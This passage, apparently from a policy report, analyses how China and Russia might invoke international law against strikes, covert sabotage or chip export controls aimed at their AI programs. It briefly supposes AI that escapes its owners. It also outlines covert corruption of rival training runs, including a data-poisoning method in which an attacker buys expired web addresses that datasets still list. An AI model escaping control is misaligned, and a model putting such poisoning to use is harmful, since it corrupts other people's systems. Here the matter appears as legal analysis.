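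Danon's argument is close to both the *Tallinn Manual*'s test of the last chance to act and Vladimir Putin's case for invading Ukraine. A "mounting" danger has not yet become an attack, so Waltz's words describe preventive force better than preemptive force. But the two governments also cited attacks that Iran and its allies had already carried out, and someone attacking a Chinese or Russian AI program might have nothing comparable to cite.

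#### China's objections

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, gave somewhat different reasons on different occasions. In *Remarks on Iran by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (Fu, 2025), he strongly condemned the bombing of facilities under IAEA safeguards, saying it seriously violated the UN Charter and Iran's sovereignty and dealt a heavy blow to the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He also said that diplomacy had not been exhausted.

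On the day the 2026 war began, Fu (2026), in *Remarks on the Situation in the Middle East*, opposed the use or threat of force in general and called it "shocking" that the attack had come during negotiations. He did not mention safeguards. In April, in his *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* on shipping in the Gulf, Fu (2026) argued that the United States and Israel had attacked without the Council's authorization and during talks, in "clear violation" of the Charter's purposes and principles.

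Fu did not discuss self-defense in any of these speeches. He did not say that Iran had attacked nobody, that the danger was not imminent, or that the response was disproportionate. Sierra Leone's delegate came closer to the legal point in June 2025, when he objected that there had been neither Council authorization nor a clear claim of self-defense against an imminent attack. China's omission fits its 2005 position paper, which left urgent threats to the Council, but not its 2025 declaration with Russia, under which the lack of authorization does not by itself settle whether force is lawful.

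#### Russia's objections

Russia disputed the evidence used to justify the strikes on Iran. In both 2025 and 2026 its representatives recalled that the United States had justified invading Iraq in 2003 with weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. In 2025 Russia's representative added that Iran had a right under the NPT to a civilian nuclear program. In February 2026, Ambassador Vassily Nebenzia called the new strikes "yet another unprovoked act of armed aggression". According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, he said that IAEA reports had never indicated that Iran might be developing nuclear weapons. He also took the American military buildup in the region as a sign that Washington had planned the attack long before.

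The comparison with Iraq is a fair warning about secret intelligence, but Nebenzia's claim about the IAEA is overstated. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and did some related work until 2009. A more defensible claim would have been that the agency had found no proof of a current weapons program.

Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its own conduct. Putin told Russians in 2022 that Ukraine wanted nuclear weapons, and he offered less evidence than Washington and Israel had about Iran's enriched uranium.

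#### What the two governments did

China and Russia opposed the strikes through draft resolutions and votes. In June 2025 they and Pakistan proposed a resolution calling for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire and a return to negotiations. The United States could have vetoed it.

In 2026 China and Russia were less protective of Iran than their speeches might suggest. After Iran struck neighboring Gulf states that hosted American bases, the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks. China and Russia could each have vetoed it but did not. On April 7, however, they vetoed a draft by Bahrain that encouraged states to deter interference with ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Fu said that China did not "go along with" Iran's attacks on the Gulf states or its blockade, but he objected that the draft ignored the causes of the war, called the situation a threat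 to international peace and provided for armed escorts. Citing Libya, he warned the Council against giving unauthorized military operations a "legal veneer". China and Russia submitted their own draft, which called for dialogue and free navigation.

After another exchange of strikes in late June, Russia's representative said that Iran had the right to self-defense like any other UN member, according to the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026). China's representative said only that force could not solve the problem and that the parties should negotiate. The partnership treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 did not oblige Russia to fight on Iran's side.

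During the war, Iran also struck Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither China nor Russia appears to have said publicly whether they were lawful targets. In April Fu asked Iran to stop attacking "relevant facilities in the Gulf" and said that non-military targets needed protection, naming energy infrastructure and shipping lanes but not data centers. China could therefore still argue either that a commercial data center is civilian or that its military customers make it a lawful target.

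### Which objections would apply to AI

The objection about Council authority would apply unchanged to a strike on an AI program. But the attacker would claim self-defense, and to rebut that claim, Beijing would have to make the argument about armed attack that Fu left out of his speeches on Iran.

If the United States bombed a Chinese data center during talks on AI safety, China could repeat Fu's 2026 objection about negotiations almost unchanged, but it could not use that objection if it had refused to talk. A government that fears an attack therefore has a reason to keep talking, and its rival has a reason to suspect, as Israel did of Iran, that the talks are a way to gain time.

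Russia's objection that nobody had proved the existence of a weapon would be stronger in the case of AI. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched uranium, and weapons experts know roughly how much of it a bomb needs. No similar measurement shows that a model has become a weapon or soon will. If a company says openly that it wants to build superintelligence, the attacker would not have to prove that ambition, but would still have to prove that the target planned to attack.

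This objection does not mean that China and Russia would accept a strike if the proof were good. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, yet in May 2026 China and Russia condemned plans for preemptive strikes, including South Korea's.

China's complaint about safeguards has no obvious equivalent for an AI program. The IAEA's member states have declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the agency's own statute, and Algeria's delegate repeated the point in June 2025. Part of the reason is that such attacks could release radiation beyond the borders of the country attacked, as Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned the Security Council. An attack on a data center doesn't carry that danger, and no international agency has put data centers under its protection.

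### How far AI resembles a nuclear program

The absence of a treaty mostly weakens the attacker's case. Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so the United States could accuse it of breaking its word. That would not have given the United States a right to bomb, but it gave the complaint a basis besides fear. A state that trains a powerful AI model has made no such promise. China and Russia would lose the argument that a treaty expressly protects peaceful development, but this would matter little, because a state does not ordinarily need a treaty to do research at home.

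The lack of inspectors hurts both sides. An attacker would have no neutral report to cite and would have to ask other governments to trust its intelligence, which Russia says they should not do after Iraq. But if a rival accused Russia of nearing superintelligence, Russia would have no clean inspection reports to point to, and could only deny the accusation or let outsiders into its laboratories. The attacker has the bigger legal problem, because a state that claims self-defense must prove its case.

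Wide civilian use of a data center also strengthens the target's case against an attack. Hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses may depend on the data center that trains a dangerous model, so destroying it could do great harm even without radiation. An attacker could reply that this mixture lets a government hide a military project behind civilian customers. Israel made a similar complaint about Iran's nuclear program. The worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for inspections than for bombing.

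The most serious difference between attacking a nuclear program and attacking an AI program may be how long the effects would last. In June 2025 Israel's ambassador said that the United States had removed "the greatest existential threat facing the free world". Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly over its nuclear program. Enrichment plants are large, specialized and hard to replace, whereas a model's weights can be copied to another site in hours, and bombs do not destroy what researchers know. If a strike on a data center would delay a rival by only a few months, the attacker would struggle to show that the strike was necessary, and might have to keep attacking.

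An attacker could reply that this is why it must act before the training run finishes. That is a better use of the last-chance argument than Israel's, but the attacker would still lack evidence that the rival means to attack.

The attacker could also say that AI is more dangerous than any bomb, because a nuclear arsenal does not improve itself or escape its owners. MAIM, the strategy of deterring a superintelligence project with threats of sabotage, depends on a claim of this kind. If the claim is true, the danger is greater than in the nuclear cases. But Kennedy's advisers also believed they faced an unprecedented threat from China, which has now had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years without using one in war. Beijing would have good reason to mention this if Washington called a Chinese AI program intolerable.

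## Whether covert sabotage breaks the law

A government unwilling to bomb a rival's data center might still secretly corrupt the rival's training data or software. Under the below-force argument, which Corn and Jensen developed with Chinese AI in mind, such sabotage is lawful if it neither uses force nor coerces anyone, because no other rule forbids it. China has said in writing that another rule does forbid such sabotage.

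### Sovereignty as a binding rule

In a December 2021 paper on cyberspace, China called state sovereignty there "a legally binding principle under international law". It wrote that a state commits a wrongful act if it infringes another state's authority over the computer infrastructure, activities and data on that state's territory, for example by penetrating networks without authorization. It also said that no state may use computers to spy on another state or access its infrastructure without permission.

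On this reading, a saboteur who breaks into a Chinese laboratory's network has violated international law even if the training run survives. A spy who only looks around has violated it too, which would make the first step of MAIM unlawful. Few governments accept this reading in full, since many spy and don't claim that international law forbids it.

China left itself some room for interpretation. Its sentence about penetrating networks also mentions "causing disruption or damage", which a lawyer could read as a condition for a violation. The flat ban on access without permission makes that reading unlikely, but China also wrote that applying the principle to particular facts "may require certain contextualization".

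British and American officials have described the law differently. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive any specific rule for cyber operations from sovereignty beyond the ban on intervention. Paul Ney, the US Defense Department's senior lawyer, was more tentative in 2020, saying there was too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally forbids cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent.

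More governments agree with China that the rule exists than agree with it on how strict the rule is. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states had published their own positions on law in cyberspace by October 2026, though Ireland counts more than 100 states if regional positions are included. Many of these governments look for some effect on the victim beyond the intrusion itself, as Costa Rica did in July 2026.

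China's best precedent is the *Nicaragua* judgment's ruling on unauthorized American flights. Israel disputes such comparisons with the physical world. Its delegate told the first full session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on the security of information technology, that data has no meaningful physical form and crosses borders instantly, so states should not presume that rules made for the physical world apply in the same way. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) is a machine transcript, so the exact wording may be off.

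#### Russia's version

Russia is less clear about whether sovereignty is a rule that hacking can break. *National position of the Russian Federation (2021)*, a page from NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE), reproduces Russia's 2021 submission to the UN. In it, Russia accepted that sovereign equality, non-interference and the ban on force apply to "information space". But it said that applying existing law there "should not be automatic", partly because people can act anonymously online. It wanted states to work out the details at the UN.

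Russia has proposed settling many of those details by treaty. In May 2023, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria circulated an outline, which the UN lists as *Letter dated 15 May 2023 from the Permanent Representatives*. The Russian Federation's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* would require states to refrain from using force against one another's information infrastructure. It would also bar them from using information technology to undermine another state's sovereignty or intentionally damage critical infrastructure.

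A saboteur could argue that Russia would not seek a treaty banning such conduct if it were already illegal. Russia could reasonably reply that treaties often restate existing law, and that nobody takes the treaty's clause on force to mean that force is lawful today. But Russia weakened that reply in July 2026, when its delegate said that the special features of the digital world "do not allow automatic and full application" of existing law. A saboteur could cite that statement to argue that the operation falls into a gap in the law.

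#### Paragraphs 21 and 22 of the joint declaration

In their 2025 declaration, China and Russia say that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to information technology, and that this area of law needs further development (paragraph 21 of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's text). They also welcome the new UN convention against cybercrime. Russia and Iran have since cited that convention as proof that existing law was insufficient. This argument is weak because the convention mainly helps police forces pursue criminals and has little to do with what one government may do to another.

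In paragraph 22, China and Russia oppose using information technology, "in particular artificial intelligence technologies", to manipulate public opinion, intervene in other countries' affairs or jeopardize their sovereignty. Beijing could quote this paragraph directly if a government sent AI agents to wreck a Chinese training run. But it gives AI programs no special protection as targets, and neither paragraph mentions self-defense, countermeasures or attribution.

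#### What the sovereignty rule might miss

China's rule covers break-ins, but sabotage does not always require one. In the cheapest known form of data poisoning, the attacker buys expired web addresses that a public dataset still lists and puts corrupted material there, which the victim then downloads voluntarily. Nobody has entered a Chinese network, so China would have to rely on broader language in its 2021 paper, which forbids states to use information technology to cause "damages" to one another or to intervene in their right to development.

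The location of the computers matters too. If a Chinese company trained a model on rented servers in Malaysia, a break-in there would violate Malaysia's sovereignty more obviously than China's. China could reply that its paper also covers networks within a state's "jurisdiction", and that states may regulate some activities abroad.

A saboteur might also tamper with chips or software before selling them. Russia's treaty would forbid such hidden functions, and Russia raised the subject again in July 2026. Kommersant, in *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action"), reports that the Russian delegate, Alexander Radovitsky, cited the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 as an example of the danger.

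### Force, self-defense and countermeasures online

China accepts that a cyber operation can be a use of force. It wrote in 2021 that a single act may violate sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force at once. It has not said how much damage an operation must cause to count as a use of force. In an earlier paper, quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, it asked states to handle the law on resorting to force "with prudence", to avoid turning cyberspace into a battlefield.

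Two writers at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, neither of whom speaks for the Russian government, also find the law unsettled. Lazari (2025), in *Qualification of Cyberattacks as “Use of Force” or “Act of Aggression”*, thinks the law does not definitively establish whether a cyberattack can be a use of force. Kozyulin (2026), in *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, writes that states lack settled criteria for distinguishing force from unfriendly but formally lawful conduct.

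Under the usual test, according to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, a cyber operation would "undoubtedly" be an armed attack only if it killed or seriously injured people or did significant damage to property. A poisoned model that just performed badly would fall well short of that, but one that caused a fatal accident at a power station might qualify.

China and Russia have been reluctant to affirm a right of self-defense against such operations. In 2017 a UN group of government experts failed to agree on a report, largely because some members would not accept text on self-defense, countermeasures and the law of armed conflict. Cuba explained its refusal publicly, and Western participants said China and Russia had objected too. Later UN texts use vaguer wording about states taking measures "recognized in the Charter".

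In July 2026 Cuba went further and said that a cyber action is not an armed attack. Ukraine replied in effect that Article 51 applies whatever means the attacker uses. China called for restraint and opposed "acts of aggression" by cyber means, and Russia asked for a treaty. Neither adopted Cuba's or Ukraine's position.

China and Russia say they worry that affirming these rights would encourage war, and the worry has some merit. A government could blame the wrong country for a cyberattack, invoke Article 51 and start bombing. But their reluctance also serves their own interests, because other states often accuse them of hacking and would have a possible legal basis for retaliation if these rights were affirmed.

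Neither government has given up its own right of self-defense. In a 2011 paper on the armed forces in information space, the Russian Defense Ministry said that Russia could respond to an escalating conflict there with individual or collective self-defense, using any means that international law allows. China's 2021 paper says states have a right to take "lawful and reasonable measures" of protection under the UN Charter, a phrase that doesn't mention self-defense but could include it.

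Russia's 2021 submission mostly restates the limits on countermeasures, including the ban on force. Yet in 2026 Russia and China both endorsed countermeasures against states that illegally seize their assets. Both governments therefore accept the principle, and seem to dislike it mainly when an accuser could use it against them. China could invoke it against a state proven to have committed sabotage.

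### Who has to prove what

Russia has asked for a binding rule that governments must substantiate any accusation of a cyberattack. In 2021 it said that, until such a rule exists, governments should not publicly blame a state "without supplying necessary technical evidence". Russia's proposed treaty would also forbid blaming a state only because an attack came from its territory, since hackers routinely work through other people's computers.

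Britain disagrees. In his 2018 speech, Wright said that a state has no legal obligation to publish the information behind an accusation. His reason was practical, since publishing it can reveal how an intelligence agency watches its targets. But if the information is withheld, other governments have to take the accusation on trust. Indonesia also told the UN forum in July 2026 that attribution should be objective, transparent and based on technical standards.

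A strict rule like Russia's would protect Russia from false accusations, but it would also help someone who had sabotaged an AI program escape blame. Sabotage of a model is slow to prove, and the evidence may lie in code and data that the laboratory wants to keep secret.

### Four cases

China and Russia have reacted publicly to several acts of sabotage and hacking. One of the four below was physical.

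| Incident | Label used | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | No formal legal label found from either government; a Russian ambassador warned of "a new Chernobyl" | Russia urged NATO to investigate |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2022 | Illegal cyberattack and data theft that endangered national security | Police investigation, technical reports, a protest to the US embassy, and a demand that Washington explain itself and stop |
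| National Time Service Center, 2025 | Cyberattack, theft of secrets and preparation for sabotage | Public accusation, condemnation by the Foreign Ministry, stronger defenses |
| Nord Stream pipelines, 2022 | "International terrorism" | Criminal case, Security Council meetings, a draft resolution for an international inquiry |

#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is thought to have ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted it. Because Stuxnet broke machinery, it is more likely to count as an illegal use of force than any data poisoning.

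Russia's complaint was mostly about safety. Stuxnet had also infected computers belonging to staff at Bushehr, a power reactor Russia was building for Iran, and Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's ambassador to NATO, feared an accident there. In September 2011 China and Russia, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a voluntary code that did not mention Stuxnet but would have committed states not to use information technology for "hostile activities or acts of aggression".

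This is weak evidence that China or Russia thought Stuxnet was lawful. Iran played down the damage and did not claim a right of self-defense, so the two governments had little to support.

#### The Chinese accusations

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the network of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defense research. It said the NSA had used 41 kinds of hacking tools and routed the attacks through computers in 17 countries. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a longer operation against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the hackers had first stolen data from employees' phones and later tried to get into the timing system, where tampering could disrupt power grids, finance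 and communications.

China did not claim that the hackers had damaged anything in either case. Under the below-force argument, it would have had little ground for complaint, but it still called the 2022 intrusion illegal, which fits its paper on sovereignty. It did not publicly describe either operation as a use of force or an armed attack, or announce a countermeasure.

The evidence was more detailed than critics of Chinese propaganda might expect. In 2022 investigators matched some of the tools to NSA software that had leaked years earlier, and noted that the attackers worked American office hours and took American holidays off. But anyone could have reused the leaked tools, and working hours are easy to fake. Western security companies have used similar clues to accuse Chinese hackers, and Beijing has not accepted them as proof.

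#### Nord Stream

On September 26, 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea off Denmark and Sweden wrecked three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines from Russia to Germany. The pipelines belonged to companies that the Russian state firm Gazprom controlled or owned outright. Four days later Vladimir Putin blamed "the Anglo-Saxons", and in October the Russian Defense Ministry accused the British navy of the attack. Britain denied the accusation.

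On March 27, 2023, Russia asked the Security Council to request an independent international investigation of the Nord Stream explosions. Brazil, China and Russia voted in favor and the other twelve members abstained, leaving the draft six votes short. Several of those who abstained said that Denmark, Germany and Sweden were already investigating. Russia complained that the three countries had shut it out, and the complaint was fair, since a Russian company had lost its pipelines. But Russia had gone against its own advice about evidence by naming culprits long before it asked for an inquiry. German prosecutors later pursued a group of Ukrainians, while Ukraine's government denied any role.

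Russia did not appear to claim self-defense, though it accused hostile states of destroying valuable property by force. By calling the explosions terrorism, Russia could treat them as a crime without saying whether they were an armed attack. It had good reason to be cautious, since the explosions happened outside its territory and the states it blamed had nuclear weapons. In June 2023 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that Moscow no longer had even a moral reason to spare its enemies' undersea cables. That sounds more like a threat of reprisal than a legal argument, and the 1970 Declaration forbids reprisals that involve force.

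In all four cases, the two governments protested or investigated and did not openly use force. This pattern is only partly reassuring, because none of the cases involved serious damage on Chinese or Russian soil.

### The accusations against China and Russia

Western governments accuse China and Russia of the same conduct that the two countries condemn. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of US energy, water and transport operators, in some cases for at least five years, so that they could disrupt these services in a crisis. Kommersant reports that in July 2026 the European Union and Britain sanctioned nine people and four organizations from Russia over alleged cyberattacks.

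China denies the Volt Typhoon charge and says Washington invented it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting, though their remarks were ambiguous. Radovitsky called the European accusations fabricated and said his accusers had offered no evidence. He argued that NATO was the real threat because it treats cyberspace as a theater of war and rehearses attacks on Russian infrastructure.

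The objection is especially strong against China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) says that no country may sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, and mentions energy, transport and water. If the Americans are right about Volt Typhoon, China has prepared to do so in all three sectors. The same passage protects the defense science and technology sector, so it would cover a Chinese laboratory that builds military AI, though it does not mention AI laboratories.

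However, hypocrisy does not make foreign sabotage of a Chinese laboratory lawful. Beijing and Moscow deny the operations rather than claim a right to carry them out, which on Kurosaki's reasoning leaves the rule intact. The British and American position that no general rule forbids intruding on foreign networks makes it hard for those governments to call Chinese intrusions illegal when they are the victims. Western statements often call such intrusions "malicious" or "irresponsible" instead.

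## Whether building advanced technology is a sovereign right

Governments can describe an AI program as a private industry, a military threat or a protected national interest, and China's program fits all three to some degree. Many of its leading developers are companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the State Council, China's cabinet, called in its 2017 AI plan for moving the technology between civilian and military use, which gives American officials some reason to see a commercial chip sale as help to the PLA. Beijing prefers to describe the program as a protected national interest. Chinese law requires the state to protect advanced technology, and Chinese diplomats say other countries have no right to hold back China's development.

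Beijing could object to a physical attack without claiming any special right to build AI, because a bomb that hit a private data center in Shanghai would violate Chinese territory just as one that hit a ministry would. It needs such a claim mainly against measures such as chip export controls, which keep a state from obtaining advanced technology. These measures, known as technology denial, don't violate Chinese territory, since a government that refuses to sell chips takes no action there.

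### Technology in China's security laws

Xi Jinping introduced the comprehensive national security concept in April 2014. He named eleven kinds of security, including not only military and territorial security but also economic, technological and information security. By 2022 an official study guide had extended the list to about twenty, with separate entries for AI and data.

The National Security Law of July 2015 turned the concept into legislation. Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which the state's major interests are "relatively free from danger", in the English version published by the Hong Kong government. Those interests include sovereignty, territorial integrity and "sustainable economic and social development". Under this definition, a foreign measure that slows China's economy can threaten national security even if nobody threatens violence.

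Several later articles apply the idea to technology. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 24 requires the state to speed up the development of "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies and to keep major technologies and projects secure. Article 25 extends this to core network technologies, important data and "development interests in cyberspace". Article 59 provides for security reviews of foreign investment, core technologies and information technology products, so officials can stop a foreign company from buying a sensitive Chinese laboratory.

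Article 18 is the most relevant to the use of force, because it requires armed forces suited to protecting China's security "and development interests". China's 2020 revision of its National Defense Law also made a threat to development interests a possible ground for national mobilization. Neither law specifies how serious such a threat would have to be.

The 2015 law does not mention AI, but later documents bring it in:

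- In May 2025 the government published a white paper on national security. Goto (2025), in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, calls it the first public document of its kind and notes how broadly China defines the subject.
- In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective in January 2026. It supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for closer monitoring of AI's risks.
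- That same month the Communist Party's Central Committee, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capacity.
- In April 2026 the State Council issued regulations on supply chains, known as Decree 834. They cite the National Security Law and require companies and research institutes to keep core technologies "safe and controllable", according to the translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*.

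Inside China, the laws and regulations give agencies powers and impose duties on companies and citizens. The white paper and the party's proposals guide officials but create no legal powers by themselves. None of these texts can change what other states owe China. Under the law of treaties, a state may not use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, so Beijing can't widen Article 51 of the UN Charter by declaring its development interests a matter of security.

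### The claimed right to development

Internationally, China bases its argument on a right to development. The main source for this right is a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986. Only the United States voted against it, and eight states abstained. The declaration calls the right to development "an inalienable human right" that belongs to every person and all peoples. It also says states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, and this clause most helps China argue against export controls.

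The declaration is still a weak basis for a claim to advanced chips. It isn't a treaty, and it makes the human person the "central subject" of development, whereas China usually speaks of what a country is due. A duty to cooperate also doesn't specify which goods one country must sell to another. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds its parties and recognizes everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it.

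China has tried to build support for its view at the UN. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which urged states not to place undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Most Western governments voted against it, partly because they saw it as an attack on the groups through which they coordinate export controls.

China did much better in July 2024, when the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. It passed without a vote, and more than 140 states sponsored it, including the United States. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", but the United States evidently did not think this committed it to selling China chips. The resolution also excludes military AI, which is what American officials say they fear.

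### Chip controls and China's response

The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States.

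Meanwhile, China built up laws to punish foreign governments and the companies that obey them. The main ones are listed below, based on the timeline in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

| Date | Measure | What it lets Chinese authorities or companies do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Unreliable Entity List | Restrict trade and investment by foreign companies that cut off Chinese partners |
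| January 2021 | Blocking rules | Forbid compliance with certain foreign laws; sue those who comply |
| June 2021 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Freeze assets and refuse visas |
| March 2025 | Regulations under that law | Stop data transfers, seize intellectual property, prevent people from leaving China |
| April 2026 | Decree 834, on supply chains | Investigate foreign restrictions and respond with trade bans or special fees |
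| April 2026 | Decree 835, on foreign jurisdiction | List those who "promote" foreign measures; act on conduct abroad with an "appropriate connection" to China |

Chinese officials now use these powers much more often. The law firm Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. On May 2, 2026, the Commerce Ministry issued its first formal order blocking American measures, according to Fangda, another law firm.

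Article 14 of Decree 834 applies when foreign restrictions "violate international law and the basic norms of international relations". This condition resembles the law on countermeasures, which permits them only after another state has broken an international obligation. But Chinese officials decide whether a violation has occurred, so they could apply the article to an unfriendly state that has broken no rule.

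#### The November 2026 rule

American controls had made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best American chips, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they could still rent time on them in data centers abroad. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such centers would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, relaying a DW report.

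On November 16 the US Commerce Department released a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips, which the department calls "Super Intelligence" items, to any data center worldwide that gives China-based companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licenses, because US officials think chips are too likely to reach China from there.

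Beijing objected the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of one country's laws inside others, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

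China's actions were milder. Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that week and said disagreements should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On November 24 China extended a pause, begun a year earlier as part of a trade truce, in its controls on gallium, germanium and antimony. The extension runs until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Extending the pause by only two months lets China threaten to restore the controls soon, but it does not appear to have imposed any new countermeasure over the rule so far.

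Indifference is unlikely to explain this restraint. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The same article describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. China has thus bargained for access to American technology, regardless of whether it claims a right to it.

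### Why a state may refuse to sell

The American case starts from the principle that if sovereignty lets China decide what its companies build, it also lets the United States decide what its companies sell. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice said that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce Department says its November rule is meant to stop foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to threaten national security.

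Guo's charge of coercion also fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of the word, which is forcing another government to make a choice it would not otherwise make. Chip controls mostly limit what China can do, whatever its government decides, and Washington has not named a policy that China could adopt to have them all lifted. The charge is more plausible when American officials relax controls in exchange for minerals, but China pressures the United States in the same negotiations.

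China has a better argument under trade law. WTO members have agreed not to ban exports except in listed circumstances. One exception covers action that a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and the United States says no panel may second-guess its use. WTO panels have disagreed. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian trade, the panel claimed the power to review Russia's use of the exception, although it then ruled for Russia. In 2022, in a case brought by China, another panel rejected the United States' security defense of its steel and aluminum tariffs. The United States might well lose a case over its chip controls too, but it could leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has not functioned since 2019.

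The objection to "long-arm jurisdiction" also has some merit. Malaysia might reasonably ask why American law should govern which customers a data center in Johor may serve. The European Community made a similar complaint in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It called the restrictions contrary to international law, and Reagan dropped them within months.

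But China has copied the practice it condemns. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule weeks later as part of the trade truce. Under Decree 835, China now claims authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" to China, a term the decree does not define.

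China's complaint that Washington stretches national security is awkward because China's own legal definition of the term includes sustainable development and is at least as broad as the American one. According to press reports in 2025, Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. Beijing can consistently answer that a country may choose self-reliance and still resent a foreign ban, but it would then be conceding that governments may restrict the technology trade for strategic reasons.

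### Russia's technological sovereignty

Russia calls much the same interest technological sovereignty, which its government's 2023 plan for technological development defines as national control over critical technologies and the ability to make products based on them. The aim had already appeared in Russia's national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in February 2024. The strategy runs to 2030 and favors Russian technology so that the country keeps the necessary degree of independence.

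Putin linked AI to sovereignty more explicitly in November 2025, when he told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia could not allow critical dependence on foreign systems because they shape what people know and think. He was mostly worried about relying on other countries' models. China also wants self-reliance, but it complains more about losing access to the hardware it needs to build its own models.

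Russia has a much smaller program to protect. In the 2024 revision of its strategy, the government put the country's supercomputing power at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of at least one exaflop by 2030. If the government counts exaflops the way AI chipmakers usually do, about a thousand H100 chips would meet that target. This is only about a third more computing than a single foreign data center may offer Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule applies. The 2024 Global AI Index, from the British company Tortoise Media, ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil.

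The state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex lead Russia's AI work. Yandex disclosed in 2025 that it had used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the starting point for training one of its main language models. Using a free foreign model is sensible when chips are scarce, but it leaves Russia short of the independence its strategy calls for.

The United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced chips in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The November 2026 rule also covers computing rented to Russian companies, since Russia is in the same American export category as China, according to UA.News. Moscow calls such sanctions illegal unless the Security Council has approved them. It responded in 2022 by letting importers bring in Western goods without the manufacturers' consent and by restricting exports of neon and other chipmaking gases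 to countries it considers unfriendly.

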